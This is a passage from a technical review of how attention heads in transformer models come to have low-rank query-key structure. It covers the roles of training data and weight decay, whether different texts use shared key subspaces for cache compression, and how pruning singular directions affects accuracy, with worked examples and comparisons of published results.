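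The results also do not carry over to other heads. The list for Llama3-8B contains 101 of the model's 1,024 heads at short distances, selected because they attend by position. Averaged over all heads, queries and keys need many more components than in slash heads. A head that attends to an earlier mention of the same name, for example, needs queries and keys that differ between tokens. For such heads, random text could remove the features that the weights respond to, and the effective rank of the logits could go up or down. Cheng and colleagues retested only the slash heads and did not measure logit spectra on random tokens.

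### Changing the training data

Experiments on a trained model can't show how training led its weights to produce these patterns. Cheng and colleagues address this with a theorem about a two-layer model trained on short regression problems. Each prompt alternates between inputs and labels, and every token vector contains the same constant part, which puts the vectors on a cone. To predict a new label, the model has to find an earlier label whose input matches the new input, so each label token must first receive information from the token before it. They prove that, with suitable RoPE frequencies, gradient descent turns the first layer into a slash head with a distance of 1. The training data thus set the distance, which is then fixed in the weights. If each label came five tokens after its input, the same reasoning would give a distance of 5.

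The theorem restricts the first layer's query and key weights to acting only on the constant part of the vectors, so this layer could not have learned to match content. The result shows that a cone is enough to produce a slash head, but not that training would lead to this solution if the weights could also act on the rest of each vector.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues on the forecasting model Chronos, in which raising the rank of the input vectors also raised that of the weights, changed the inputs to training directly. Chronos divides the range of possible numbers into small intervals and normally learns an input vector for each. For the experiment, they fixed these vectors in advance using the formula

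$$\Phi_k(x) = T_1(x/15)\,u_1 + T_2(x/15)\,u_2 + \dots + T_k(x/15)\,u_k.$$

Here $x$ is a number in the series, and 15 is the largest number the model represents. The $u$'s are random perpendicular unit vectors, and the $T$'s are Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that starts with $T_1(z) = z$ and $T_2(z) = 2z^2 - 1$. All numbers lie on a straight line when $k = 1$, and on a curve that winds through $k$ dimensions when $k$ is larger. The series to be forecast stay the same, and only the number of directions that represent them changes.

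Yu and colleagues measured the rank of the query weights by counting the singular values above a set fraction of the largest one. This count rose as $k$ went from 1 to 32 while the hidden dimension stayed at 512, so the input vectors caused the rise.

At the lowest ranks, however, the change may affect more than dimension. Chronos is based on T5, which rescales each vector to a standard length before attention. With $k = 1$, the first layer's heads therefore receive nearly the same vector for every positive number, and nearly the opposite vector for every negative number. They receive less information as a result, which could itself lead to simpler weights.

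The experiment also measured $W_Q$ for whole layers, not the query-key matrix of each head or the logits. A separate test suggests that this distinction matters. In Chronos models with a width of 1,024, adding heads raised the rank of a layer's full query matrix, while the rank of each head's part stayed roughly constant. The heads used different combinations of the same few input directions.

### How input directions enter the weights

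Gradient descent builds a head's weights partly out of its training inputs, which explains much of this result. For the query weights, the gradient has the form

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = \sum_i g_i x_i^T,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to the query of token $i$. If a layer's inputs occupy $k$ dimensions, everything that plain gradient descent adds to $W_Q$ therefore has rank at most $k$, however long training lasts. (Most large models use the optimiser Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its steps can also reach other directions.) In later layers, the inputs occupy more directions because the layers before them are nonlinear.

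Trained weights also depend on their starting values. Yu and colleagues tracked the singular values of the query weights while training a six-layer Chronos, which starts with very small weights. The low-rank structure appeared as the leading singular values grew. Suppose all 512 singular values start at 0.01 and training raises five of them to 1. Only those five are then above 5% of the largest, although the other 507 have not changed. If all had started at 0.1, all 512 would be above that threshold. Yu and colleagues point out that nothing in training would push a model with large starting weights to remove directions it doesn't need. Two models trained on the same data from different starting weights could therefore have very different weight spectra.

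### Weight decay

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so a direction that receives no gradient updates shrinks toward zero. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are typical settings, an unused direction would keep about 5% of its initial strength after 100,000 steps.

It also affects directions that the model does use. Weight decay acts as a penalty on the summed squares of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but only their product $M$ affects the scores (leaving RoPE aside). Among all pairs of weights that give the same $M$, the smallest penalty is

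$$\min_{W_Q^T W_K = M}\left(\|W_Q\|^2 + \|W_K\|^2\right) = 2\,(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots),$$

where the $\sigma$'s are the singular values of $M$. To see why, take a single direction to which the query weights contribute a factor $a$ and the key weights a factor $b$, with $ab = \sigma$. The penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when the factors are equal, and it is then $2\sigma$.

The weight-decay penalty depends on the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm, rather than the sum of their squares, so it favours concentrated spectra. A matrix with one singular value of 2 and a matrix with four singular values of 1 have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is twice as large for the second. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) credit earlier theoretical work with establishing the link between weight decay and this norm in attention.

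A penalty on the sum of the singular values can remove weak directions completely. Suppose the data alone would give a direction the singular value $s$, and changing it to $\sigma$ adds half the squared difference to the loss. With a penalty of $\epsilon\sigma$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is $s - \epsilon$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 1.5, singular values of 5, 2 and 1 become 3.5, 0.5 and 0. A penalty on the squared singular values would instead shrink all three by the same factor and leave the effective rank unchanged.

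With RoPE, the relationship is looser. Half the weight penalty is still at least as large as the nuclear norm of the query-key matrix at any distance. But pairs of weights that give the same $M$ at one distance are no longer interchangeable, because they may give different scores at other distances.

### Predicting the learned spectrum

Boncoraglio and colleagues worked out what spectrum a head should learn when training data and weight decay act together. In their model, a hidden query-key matrix $M_0$ generates noisy target outputs, and a single attention head has to learn $M_0$ from examples. The head uses the same weights for queries and keys, which makes its query-key matrix $M$ symmetric. The input vectors are random and have equal variance in every direction, so the structure of the learned matrix cannot come from unevenness in the inputs.

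For large dimensions, they derive the formula

$$\hat{M} = \eta\,\text{ReLU}\left(M_0 + \delta Z - \epsilon I\right).$$

Up to normalisation, $\hat{M}$ has the same spectrum as the learned matrix. $Z$ is a random symmetric matrix, and the ReLU sets negative eigenvalues to zero. $\delta$ measures the noise from the limited number of examples, $\epsilon$ is the threshold that weight decay creates, and $\eta$ is an overall scale. The training setup determines all three.

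For example, suppose $M_0$ has eigenvalues 5, 2 and 0.8, with all others zero, and $\delta$ is 1. In high dimensions, the noise alone has eigenvalues between −2 and 2. Adding this noise to $M_0$ moves the two larger eigenvalues to 5.2 and 2.5, while the one at 0.8 can no longer be distinguished from the noise. With a threshold of 2.2, the learned matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 3.0 and 0.3. With a threshold of 1, these become 4.2 and 1.5, but about a fifth of the noise directions also keep nonzero eigenvalues. The same task can thus produce a rank-two matrix or one with a long tail, depending on weight decay. More examples reduce $\delta$, so weaker parts of $M_0$ can be distinguished from the noise.

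Boncoraglio and colleagues trained small attention layers with Adam, and the layers' spectra closely matched the predicted ones. When they instead trained $M$ as a single matrix with a penalty on its squared entries, the test error was higher for low-rank targets. Splitting $M$ into query and key weights therefore makes weight decay favour low-rank solutions, as well as saving computation. When the eigenvalues of $M_0$ follow a power law, the theory predicts that the head learns the corresponding directions from strongest to weakest as the number of examples grows.

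The model is much simpler than a language model. The main simulations used sequences of only two tokens, and real heads have separate query and key weights and inputs that are far from evenly spread across directions. Still, the model helps separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the task. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the weights became low-rank because the inputs occupied few directions, whereas here the inputs fill every direction and the weights become low-rank because the task depends on only a few relations between tokens. With such inputs, the logits take their spectrum from the learned matrix, so measuring the finished head would point to the weights as the source of the low rank, even though the training task made the weights low-rank.

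These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Lee's conjecture. If the vectors that reach a head varied in the same few dimensions on all text, training would strengthen only those directions, weight decay would weaken the others, and the head should end up with a steep weight spectrum, as in Chronos. Lee found fairly flat spectra instead. Large starting weights or too little weight decay could explain this, particularly in GPT-2, whose weight spectrum is close to an untrained one. Or each text may use only a few of a head's directions, but different texts use different ones, so the training data as a whole keep most of them in use.

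## Whether different texts use the same subspace

If a head's logits have an effective rank of 10 on both a novel and a news article, the two texts may use the same ten directions or different ones. Lee's counts barely change from text to text, which is consistent with either possibility.

If different texts use the same directions, the cause must be something that stays the same across texts. This could be the model or a feature of nearly all language, such as common words and punctuation. If the directions differ, the particular text matters.

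Whether different texts use the same subspace also matters to engineers who want to shrink the key-value cache. This cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while a model generates text, and it can take as much memory as the model's weights. One way to shrink it is to store only each key's components along a few directions. If all texts use the same directions, engineers can compute them once and reuse them. Otherwise they need to compute new ones for every text, as Lee recommends.

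### Measuring the overlap

Different texts can be compared using a head's keys, which have the same $d_h$ coordinates on every text, but not using the singular vectors of $Z$, which have one entry per token. If a text's keys are the rows of a matrix, one per token, then the matrix's top $r$ right singular vectors are the $r$ directions that fit the keys best. With these vectors as the columns of $V$, the matrix $P = VV^T$ projects any key onto the subspace they span.

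Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowKV*, measure the overlap of two such subspaces with

$$D(P_1, P_2) = \frac{\langle P_1, P_2\rangle}{r},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Another way to get the same number is to take $r$ perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, project them onto the other, and average the squared lengths that remain. $D$ is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

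For example, let the keys have three coordinates and let $r = 2$. The first text uses the first two coordinates, and the second text uses the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8):

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.36&0.48\\0&0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matching entries give 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, so $D$ = 0.68. This is close to chance, since two random planes in three dimensions have an average $D$ of 0.67. In general, the chance level is $r/d$ for $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, so interpreting $D$ requires knowing $r$ and $d$.

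$D$ also weights all $r$ directions equally, regardless of how large the keys are along each one. Suppose the keys of two texts have exactly the same second moments in 128 dimensions, with an amplitude of 10 along two directions and 1 along the other 126. For $r = 10$, the SVD finds the two strong directions in both texts but picks the other eight roughly at random. $D$ is then only about 0.25, although the texts have the same structure. Projecting one text's keys onto the other's subspace would still keep about 64% of their summed squares, almost the same as projecting them onto their own. $D$ can also overstate similarity, since two subspaces that share nine directions out of ten have a $D$ of at least 0.9, even if the tenth is the strongest direction in one of the texts. The share of a text's summed squares that another text's subspace keeps is therefore worth reporting alongside $D$.

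### Findings from 2021 to 2024

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation*, compared the attention scores (logits) instead of the keys. They could do this because they cut every input to 128 tokens, so each table of logits had 16,384 entries. They treated each table as one vector, pooled the vectors from every layer and head of BERT over English Wikipedia, and computed the main components. The top 200 captured more than 90% of the summed squares. Components from the whole model also captured most of the scores in single layers, and the main components from different datasets overlapped heavily. The top 250 from BERT-base captured more than 70% of the summed squares in BERT-large.

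This result concerns patterns over positions, not directions in the space of keys, so it is weaker evidence for a shared subspace than it appears. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that their count is different from the rank of a single score table. The leading components are mostly shifted diagonals, where tokens attend to others a fixed distance away, so the structure BERT's score tables share across texts is largely positional. Each shifted diagonal counts as one component in their analysis, although as a table it has a nearly flat spectrum. In contrast, a head that gives every name a bonus would have a rank-one table on each text, but the names appear in different positions, so each text would add a new component.

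In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on three English corpora (WikiText-2, C4 and BookCorpus) and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the keys of each head. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most around their mean. For heads with 128 dimensions, about 80 directions accounted for 90% of the variance, and each layer needed nearly the same number on all three corpora. They took this as a sign that the low-dimensional structure of keys is consistent across datasets. But their evidence is only that the number of directions is similar, and keys could occupy different 80-dimensional subspaces on two corpora and still give the same number.

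Sun and colleagues fed Llama-3.1-8B 16,000-token texts from PG-19, a collection of old books, and compared the subspaces spanned by the top 256 directions of each text's pre-RoPE keys. The subspaces of separate texts did not overlap strongly, but those of a text and its continuation did. The comparison must have joined the key heads of a layer, since a single head has only 128 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has eight key heads per layer, or 1,024 dimensions in total, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.25.

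The result for continuations is less impressive than it sounds, because the longer text seems to consist of the original 16,000 tokens plus 2,000 new ones. If so, eight-ninths of it was identical to the shorter text, and a high overlap was almost certain. Comparing the first half of a book with its second half would be a fairer test, and it would also show how much overlap to expect between different samples of the same text.

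### One projection for all texts

Anyone who compresses a key-value cache with a fixed projection assumes that new texts will use the same directions as the texts used to compute it. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) used one projection for the keys of a whole model. They undid the position rotation, joined the keys from all layers and heads into one long vector per token, and computed a single PCA basis from about 160,000 tokens of web pages and mathematical reasoning. They computed another basis for the values. Their method gives the most bits to the strongest directions and none to many of the weak ones. At 16-fold compression, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters lost less than one point on each of five tasks.

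They also varied the calibration text. With Mistral NeMo 12B at 32-fold compression, scores were within 1.3 points of each other whether the calibration set contained web pages, mathematics or both. The choice mattered much more at 256-fold compression. On a task of looking up values in a long list, the model scored 14 with web pages, 21 with mathematics and 40 with both. Calibrating on code alone also lowered scores on school mathematics problems, though the model could still retrieve facts from its context.

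A fixed basis does well here partly because it has room for directions that matter to only a few texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the joined keys have 32,768 dimensions, and Staniszewski and Łańcucki keep up to 10,000 principal directions before allocating bits. Rarely needed directions can stay in the basis at low precision, so the result is weak evidence that texts share a small subspace.

In *VarRate*, Esmat, Shah and Jannesari (2026) computed one basis per layer from six texts and reused it for 16 tasks. Rebuilding the basis from other examples or other tasks changed the results by at most 1.8 points. However, their method also stores every sixteenth token exactly and describes each remaining token by its difference from the average of the four most similar stored tokens. The exact tokens therefore already contain much of what is specific to a text, and the fixed basis has to cover only the differences.

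The basis was also less reliable when every token got the same number of directions. With a fifth of the original memory, this uniform allocation scored 30.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, versus 48.8 without compression. Giving more directions to the tokens that receive the most attention raised the score to 48.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, uniform allocation lost only 2.5 points. So a fixed basis for keys and values can drop directions that matter for important tokens, and how often this happens depends on the model.

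### Projections that follow the text

In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a basis from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), their calibration text, and applied it to news articles (MultiNews). The basis missed 3.5% of the summed squares on the calibration text and 25.5% on the news. After they updated it on a short stretch of the news data, it missed 9.7% on the news.

Their overlap measure is the same as $D$. The original basis had an overlap of 0.597 with the best basis for the news, and updating it raised this only to 0.653. Their table doesn't give the rank for these figures, so they are hard to judge. If the subspaces had 77 of 128 dimensions, as in one of the paper's main settings, random subspaces would also overlap by 0.60. But a random subspace of that size would miss 40% of the sum of squares on average, so the Wikipedia basis would still fit the news better than chance.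 The two texts probably share the strongest directions but differ in many of the weaker ones.

The 25.5% loss may also understate the problem. Zhu and colleagues define the best basis from the keys' second moments, without subtracting the mean key. Any basis could easily keep a large mean, but the differences between tokens' keys lie in what remains after the mean is subtracted. If the mean made up half of the keys' total squared norm and the basis kept all of it, the basis would lose about half of the remainder.

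Several experiments compare a fixed basis with one that adapts to the text, at the same nominal rank. The scores are averages over the tasks of two benchmarks. LongBench has questions and other tasks on long documents, and RULER mostly tests retrieval from long artificial texts.

| Source | Model and benchmark | Share of dimensions kept | Fixed basis | Basis that follows the text | No compression |
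|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LongChat-7B, RULER | 80% | 28.4 | 44.9 | 74 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LongChat-7B, RULER | 60% | 23.4 | 40.0 | 74 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 80% | 29.5 | 29.8 | 33.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 60% | 15.7 | 20.7 | 33.7 |
| Abdali and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 80% | 47.4 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Abdali and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 60% | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.5 |

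The large differences on RULER arise mostly because the full method of Zhu and colleagues also stores, at full rank, the tokens that fit the basis worst, and the fixed baseline doesn't. When they added the two parts one at a time, on four of the RULER tasks, storing those tokens at full rank raised the average from 39 to 57. Updating the basis to follow the text then added about two points, raising the average to 59. (The paper prints 60, but its columns average 59.) Their update changes the basis gradually, so a basis computed from scratch for each text might have added more.

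*AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) computes a new basis for every prompt and compares this method with KQ-SVD, which derives its basis from a calibration set. The per-prompt basis was 1.1 points better when both methods kept about 102 of 128 dimensions, and 2.6 points better when both kept about 77.

Even this comparison does not cleanly test whether the directions change. Abdali and colleagues ran every method with its released settings and matched only the memory, so the methods differ in more than where the basis comes from. For example, their own method computes the prompt's attention from exact keys and stores the most recent tokens exactly. Such details can matter more than the basis. In the LongBench test of Zhu and colleagues, using exact keys for the prompt raised the score at 60% from 20.7 to 28.5.

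A per-prompt basis does not always do better, either. Staniszewski and Łańcucki compared their fixed basis with xKV, which runs an SVD for each prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two scored within a point of each other on four of five tasks. On the fifth, questions about research papers, the fixed basis scored 40.7 and xKV 35.6, although the fixed basis used less memory. The two methods used different ranks, so this mainly shows that storing many directions with few bits each can work better than keeping a few directions tailored to the prompt.

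How a method chooses directions within one prompt makes a larger difference. Abdali and colleagues want a rank-$r$ replacement $X$ for the keys $K$ that changes the logits as little as possible, so they minimise

$$\|Q(K - X)^T\|^2 = \|(K - X)\,C_Q^{1/2}\|^2, \qquad C_Q = Q^T Q,$$

where $Q$ holds the queries. As in the A3 method, the solution is to truncate the SVD of the weighted matrix, here $K C_Q^{1/2}$, and undo the weighting. They weight values in a similar way, by how much attention each token receives. Keeping 64 of 128 dimensions, this method scored 36.0 with Phi-4 and 51.8 with Qwen3-8B on LongBench. An ordinary SVD of the same prompt's keys and values scored 31.0 and 43.3. Both bases fit the prompt at hand, yet they differ by 5 to 8.5 points. The directions in which keys are large are therefore a poor guide to the ones attention uses, and comparing the key subspaces of two texts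 can't fully answer whether their logits use the same directions.

### One document or a pool

In *SD-Cache*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count of how many directions a single document uses. They ran Qwen3-4B on 12 documents of 768 tokens, dropped the first token because it acts as an attention sink, and subtracted each document's mean key. For the median head, 43 of 128 directions held 90% of the variance in the pre-RoPE keys. Reaching 90% took 77 directions for values and 103 for random Gaussian vectors. A perfectly flat spectrum would take 116, and the Gaussian count is slightly lower because the sample is small.

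*Loki*'s figure of about 80 comes from whole corpora. It is tempting to read the rise from 43 to 80 as proof that documents use different directions, since a pool of documents that all had the same second moments would need no more directions than each one does. But the rise is compatible with very different amounts of sharing. In both of these examples, every document spreads its keys evenly over 40 of a head's 128 directions:

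| | Same 32 directions in every document, 8 others at random | 40 directions at random from a common set of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 90%, one document | 36 | 36 |
| Needed for 90%, large pool | 80 | 80 |
| Average overlap $D$ of two documents | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Squares kept by the best fixed 80 directions | 90% | 91% |
| Squares kept by the best fixed 40 directions | 82% | 45% |

Both columns have the same count for one document and the same count for the pool, but a fixed projection onto 40 directions would work tolerably in one case and badly in the other. With 80 directions, the two cases would barely differ.

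Besides differing in pooling, the two counts come from different models, and Qwen3 normalises its keys before rotating them, which the models in *Loki* don't do. PCA on a pool subtracts one mean for all documents, so differences between the documents' mean keys count as variance. Chen and colleagues removed these differences by centring each document separately. Some of the rise from 43 to 80 could therefore come from shifts in the mean key, and computing both counts from the same recorded keys would show how much. These shifts can still affect a head's attention weights, because with RoPE a mean added to the keys before rotation changes the scores by an amount that varies with distance.

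Joining heads can also lower the measured overlap between texts. Suppose two heads have one-dimensional keys. If the keys rise and fall together in one text, the joined keys lie along (1, 1), and if one rises as the other falls in another text, they lie along (1, −1). The joined subspaces then have an overlap of 0, although each head uses the same single direction in both texts. The low overlap that Sun and colleagues found between books could partly have this cause, with each head keeping its directions and only the relations between heads changing.

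Joining heads also makes their keys look more compressible. Sun and colleagues could shrink a layer's keys more than sixfold without losing accuracy on a retrieval task, which leaves about 170 of 1,024 directions, or 21 per head. That is half of what Chen and colleagues counted for a typical head, though their count was based on variance rather than accuracy. Joined keys may compress further because heads carry overlapping information about the same tokens. Staniszewski and Łańcucki found that the keys of two heads usually have a cosine similarity below 0.2, but that the similarity rises substantially if one head's keys are first rotated to match the other's.

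Logits need fewer directions still, about ten for 90% in Lee's heads with 128 dimensions. This count can be lower than the 43 for keys because logits also depend on the queries, which are large along some key directions and small along others. The method of Abdali and colleagues also gives counts for logits, because its weighted keys, $K C_Q^{1/2}$, have the same singular values as the unscaled logits, $QK^T$. To keep 99.7% of the summed squares in Phi-4, it used about 65 of 128 directions for the weighted keys and 127 for the weighted values. By default, the method sets the rank by the head that needs the most directions, so most heads would need fewer.

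### Does the projection change with every context?

One basis can serve many texts if it keeps enough directions, so Lee's claim that useful projections change with every context is too strong if taken literally. Staniszewski and Łańcucki's results hold for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents. The shared query direction that Godey and colleagues identified in the heads of Llama models also hardly depended on the dataset.

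The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that texts share their strongest directions and differ in the weaker ones. In each comparison on LongBench, the advantage of adapting to the text grew as the number of directions fell, from 0.3 to 5.0 points for Zhu and colleagues and from 1.1 to 2.6 for Abdali and colleagues. The choice of calibration text likewise mattered little at 32-fold compression and a lot at 256-fold. These results fit the weaker claim, but harsher compression also magnifies any other difference between two methods.

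Some of the change in the subspace seems to depend more on the kind of text than on the individual document. Zhu and colleagues updated their basis on a small part of the news data, and the error fell by more than half on the news data as a whole. News articles probably share much of what the Wikipedia basis lacked. The poor results of code-only calibration on mathematics problems also suggest that the kind of text matters. A few projections, one for each kind of text, might therefore provide most of the benefit Lee seeks from a new projection for every context.

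None of these comparisons tests a basis as small as the roughly ten dimensions that Lee's logits need. The tests of fixed against adapted bases keep 77 or more of a head's 128 dimensions. A fixed basis of that size can include the ten directions that one text uses, even if another text uses ten different ones.

A direct test would compare logits, one head at a time. It would take the ten key directions that best preserve text A's row-centred logits, using the query weighting of Abdali and colleagues, then compress text B's keys with those directions and measure the squared error in B's logits. With B's own ten directions, the error would be about 10% for Lee's median head, by the definition of effective rank. An error of 12% with A's directions would therefore mean that the texts share a subspace, while 60% would mean that they don't. Directions from another part of B would show how much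 of the difference is sampling error, and directions from random tokens would show how much any text shares with input that isn't language. The test needs only recorded queries and keys, and Lee's five books would be enough to start.

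## Experiments that remove singular directions

The squared error in a head's logits is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Removing 10% of the logits' summed squares can leave a head's attention almost unchanged, while removing a tiny fraction can shift it to different tokens. Researchers therefore test which singular directions matter by removing some of them and measuring the effect on attention weights, prediction error or task scores.

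### Variance is not importance

Suppose a query's logits are 12 and 11 for two keys and range evenly from −4 to 4 for the other 254. The two leading keys then get about 73% and 27% of the attention. An approximation that gives both a logit of 11.5 moves 23% of the attention from the first to the second, although its squared error is only 0.03% of the sum of the row's squared logits.

A much larger error can be harmless. If a key's logit fell from −4 to −8, the squared error would be 32 times as large as in the first case, but the attention would hardly change, because that key got almost none to begin with. Fan (2026), in *Q-First*, gives the general rule. If a head's output is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value, then a small change in the logit $s_j$ has the effect

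$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o).$$

The error matters only if the token gets some attention and its value differs from the head's current output. The singular values of the logits contain no information about either.

A component of $M$ can also have no effect on attention, even if it has the largest singular value, because adding a constant to a whole row of logits doesn't change the softmax output. Row-centring removes such constants from the logits but doesn't change the singular values of $M$.

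*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that keeping only the 64 strongest of 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 524. Keeping 256 directions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

Salfati explains this by defining importance as variance times sensitivity, where sensitivity is how much a small disturbance along a direction changes the model's predictions. But Salfati also found that sensitivity was about the same in every direction, so importance would depend mostly on variance. A more likely explanation is the first token, whose vector is often very large. It could account for most of the variance by itself, and the strongest directions would then represent that token rather than the differences among the others. The experiment concerns hidden states, so it doesn't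 show how many directions attention logits need.

### Ranking by singular value alone

In *CLOVER*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed directions from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, without using any text. They decomposed each head's $M$ and dropped its weakest singular directions, the same share in every layer. For comparison, they dropped each head's original dimensions with the smallest norms. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 14.78.

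| Share removed | Perplexity, weakest singular directions | Perplexity, weakest original dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 15.89 | 33.76 |
| 25% | 17.45 | 78.36 |
| 50% | 35.12 | 338.9 |
| 75% | 187.4 | 708.8 |

They pruned the value and output weights in the same way, so the query-key matrices account for only part of the damage. Even so, the table contradicts Lee's statement that the flat spectrum "rules out weight-based compression", because removing a quarter of the directions raises perplexity by only 18%. But the weights alone don't allow much more compression than that. Removing half of the directions more than doubles perplexity, whereas Lee found that two components account for 90% of the sum of squares in the smallest GPT-2's logits.

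In some models, the singular values of the attention weights are far from equal. Meng and colleagues removed 56% of the query-key parameters and 37% of the value-output parameters from the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3, all in directions with singular values close to zero. The model then made one error in transcribing the only recording they showed, so the result illustrates the redundancy but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

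Fan's results on Qwen3-0.6B show that a summary statistic such as stable rank can understate the rank a model needs. The query and key weights of a layer have stable ranks of about 48 and 44, out of a possible 1,024. Cutting both matrices to rank 48 raised the prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte, from a baseline of about 0.9. At rank 512, the increase was still 0.15. Stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, and the same matrices need 918 directions to capture 99% of the sum of their squared singular values.

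Fan truncated whole layers, which is harsher than truncating each head to the same rank. The 16 query heads of a layer would have to share 48 input directions, or three each if they all used different ones.

### Ranking by weights and data

The SVD-Attention method of Sanyal and colleagues adds information about the inputs. For each head, it computes the singular value decomposition of $M$. It then runs the model once on a calibration set and records the vectors that enter the head. For every singular direction, it measures the variance of these vectors across the tokens of a text, once along the query side and once along the key side, and averages over texts. The score of direction $i$ is

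$$s_i = \sigma_i \sqrt{a_i b_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the query-side variance and $b_i$ the key-side variance. The method sorts the directions by score and keeps the smallest set that holds at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the total. New query and key weights, built from these directions, replace the old ones without any retraining.

An example with two directions shows how the ranking can change:

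| Direction | Singular value | Query-side variance | Key-side variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose every key has a component of about 2 along direction A. For a query with a component of 1, this direction adds about 10 to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The same query might add 1 to one key's logit and subtract 1 from another's along direction B, which gives the first key $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as the second. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, ranking by score would keep only B, while ranking by singular value would keep only A, since it holds 5/6 of the total, and the head would then attend almost uniformly.

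Sanyal and colleagues compared the two rankings in RoBERTa-base on NewsQA, where the model must find the answer to a question in a news article. The unmodified model's F1, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, is 70.81. They truncated layers 4 to 7 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Ranking with the data term lowered F1 to 59.77. Ranking by singular value alone lowered it to 20.73, even though it kept about ten more directions per head. In the image classifier ViT-B, accuracy differed between the two rankings by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

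The RoBERTa result is direct evidence that the strongest directions of $M$ aren't always the ones a head uses. Which directions matter depends on how the weights and inputs align. But Sanyal and colleagues didn't test a ranking by variance alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the singular values contribute. The same number of randomly chosen directions would also have been a useful baseline.

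The score also gives zero to directions along which all queries have the same nonzero component but the keys differ, although these directions affect attention. Removing them may cause some of the damage in sensitive layers. A corrected score could use the second moment on the query side and keep the variance on the key side.

### Some layers tolerate truncation and others don't

Removing more than half of the directions in RoBERTa's last four layers lowered its F1 score by 0.16 points on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Sanyal and colleagues kept an average of 49, 38 and 29 of the 64 directions per head in those layers, and F1 was 83.24, 83.09 and 82.85, respectively. The unmodified model scored 83.01.

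The same threshold can do serious damage elsewhere in the same model:

| Model and measure | $\epsilon$ | Unmodified | Tolerant layers | Sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.3 | 83.01 | 82.85 (8–11) | 52.23 (4–7) |
| RoBERTa, NewsQA, F1 | 0.3 | 70.81 | 69.06 (8–11) | 59.77 (4–7) |
| Llama-2-7B, WikiText-2, perplexity | 0.1 | 5.47 | 5.58 (8–11) | 8.11 (4–7) |
| ViT-B, ImageNet, accuracy | 0.1 | 81.08 | 77.94 (6–8) | 71.63 (9–11) |

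The largest difference was in MiniLM, a small language model, on NewsQA. F1 was 55.58 after truncating the tolerant layers and 5.94 after truncating the same number of other layers.

A fixed $\epsilon$ removes the same share of the summed scores in each layer, but the number of directions removed can vary widely between layers. In ViT-B, the first three layers lost about four times as many directions as the last three, judging by the reduction in computation, but accuracy was higher after truncating the first three (77.22) than after truncating the last three (71.63). The score can therefore be used to rank directions within a head, but not to predict how much a given cut will reduce accuracy in a particular layer.

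Sanyal and colleagues say their method flags the tolerant layers as redundant, and they call the method predictive. However, they don't state how they choose layers from the scores. Choosing the layers with the most low-scoring directions would have selected the first three in ViT-B, but they report layers 6 to 8 as flagged. Their layer-by-layer tables look more like a search for the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. The layers do differ in tolerance, but the evidence that the scores predicted this difference is weak.

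They also found that the late layers were tolerant in question answering and image segmentation, while the early to middle layers were tolerant in sentiment classification, image classification and text generation. Their explanation is that finding an answer in a passage requires token-level detail from the earlier layers. Each type of task was tested on only one or two models, so the pattern could also reflect differences between the models.

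### How much the calibration set matters

The choice of calibration texts had little effect in the tolerant layers, whereas it should have a large effect if the useful directions changed with every text. In RoBERTa's last four layers on SQuAD 2.0, F1 stayed between 82.85 and 83.10 as the calibration set grew from 100 to 19,548 examples. In layers 4 to 7, which are more sensitive, F1 varied between 51.8 and 57.0. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, accuracy across five random calibration samples had a standard deviation of at most 0.39 points at every $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

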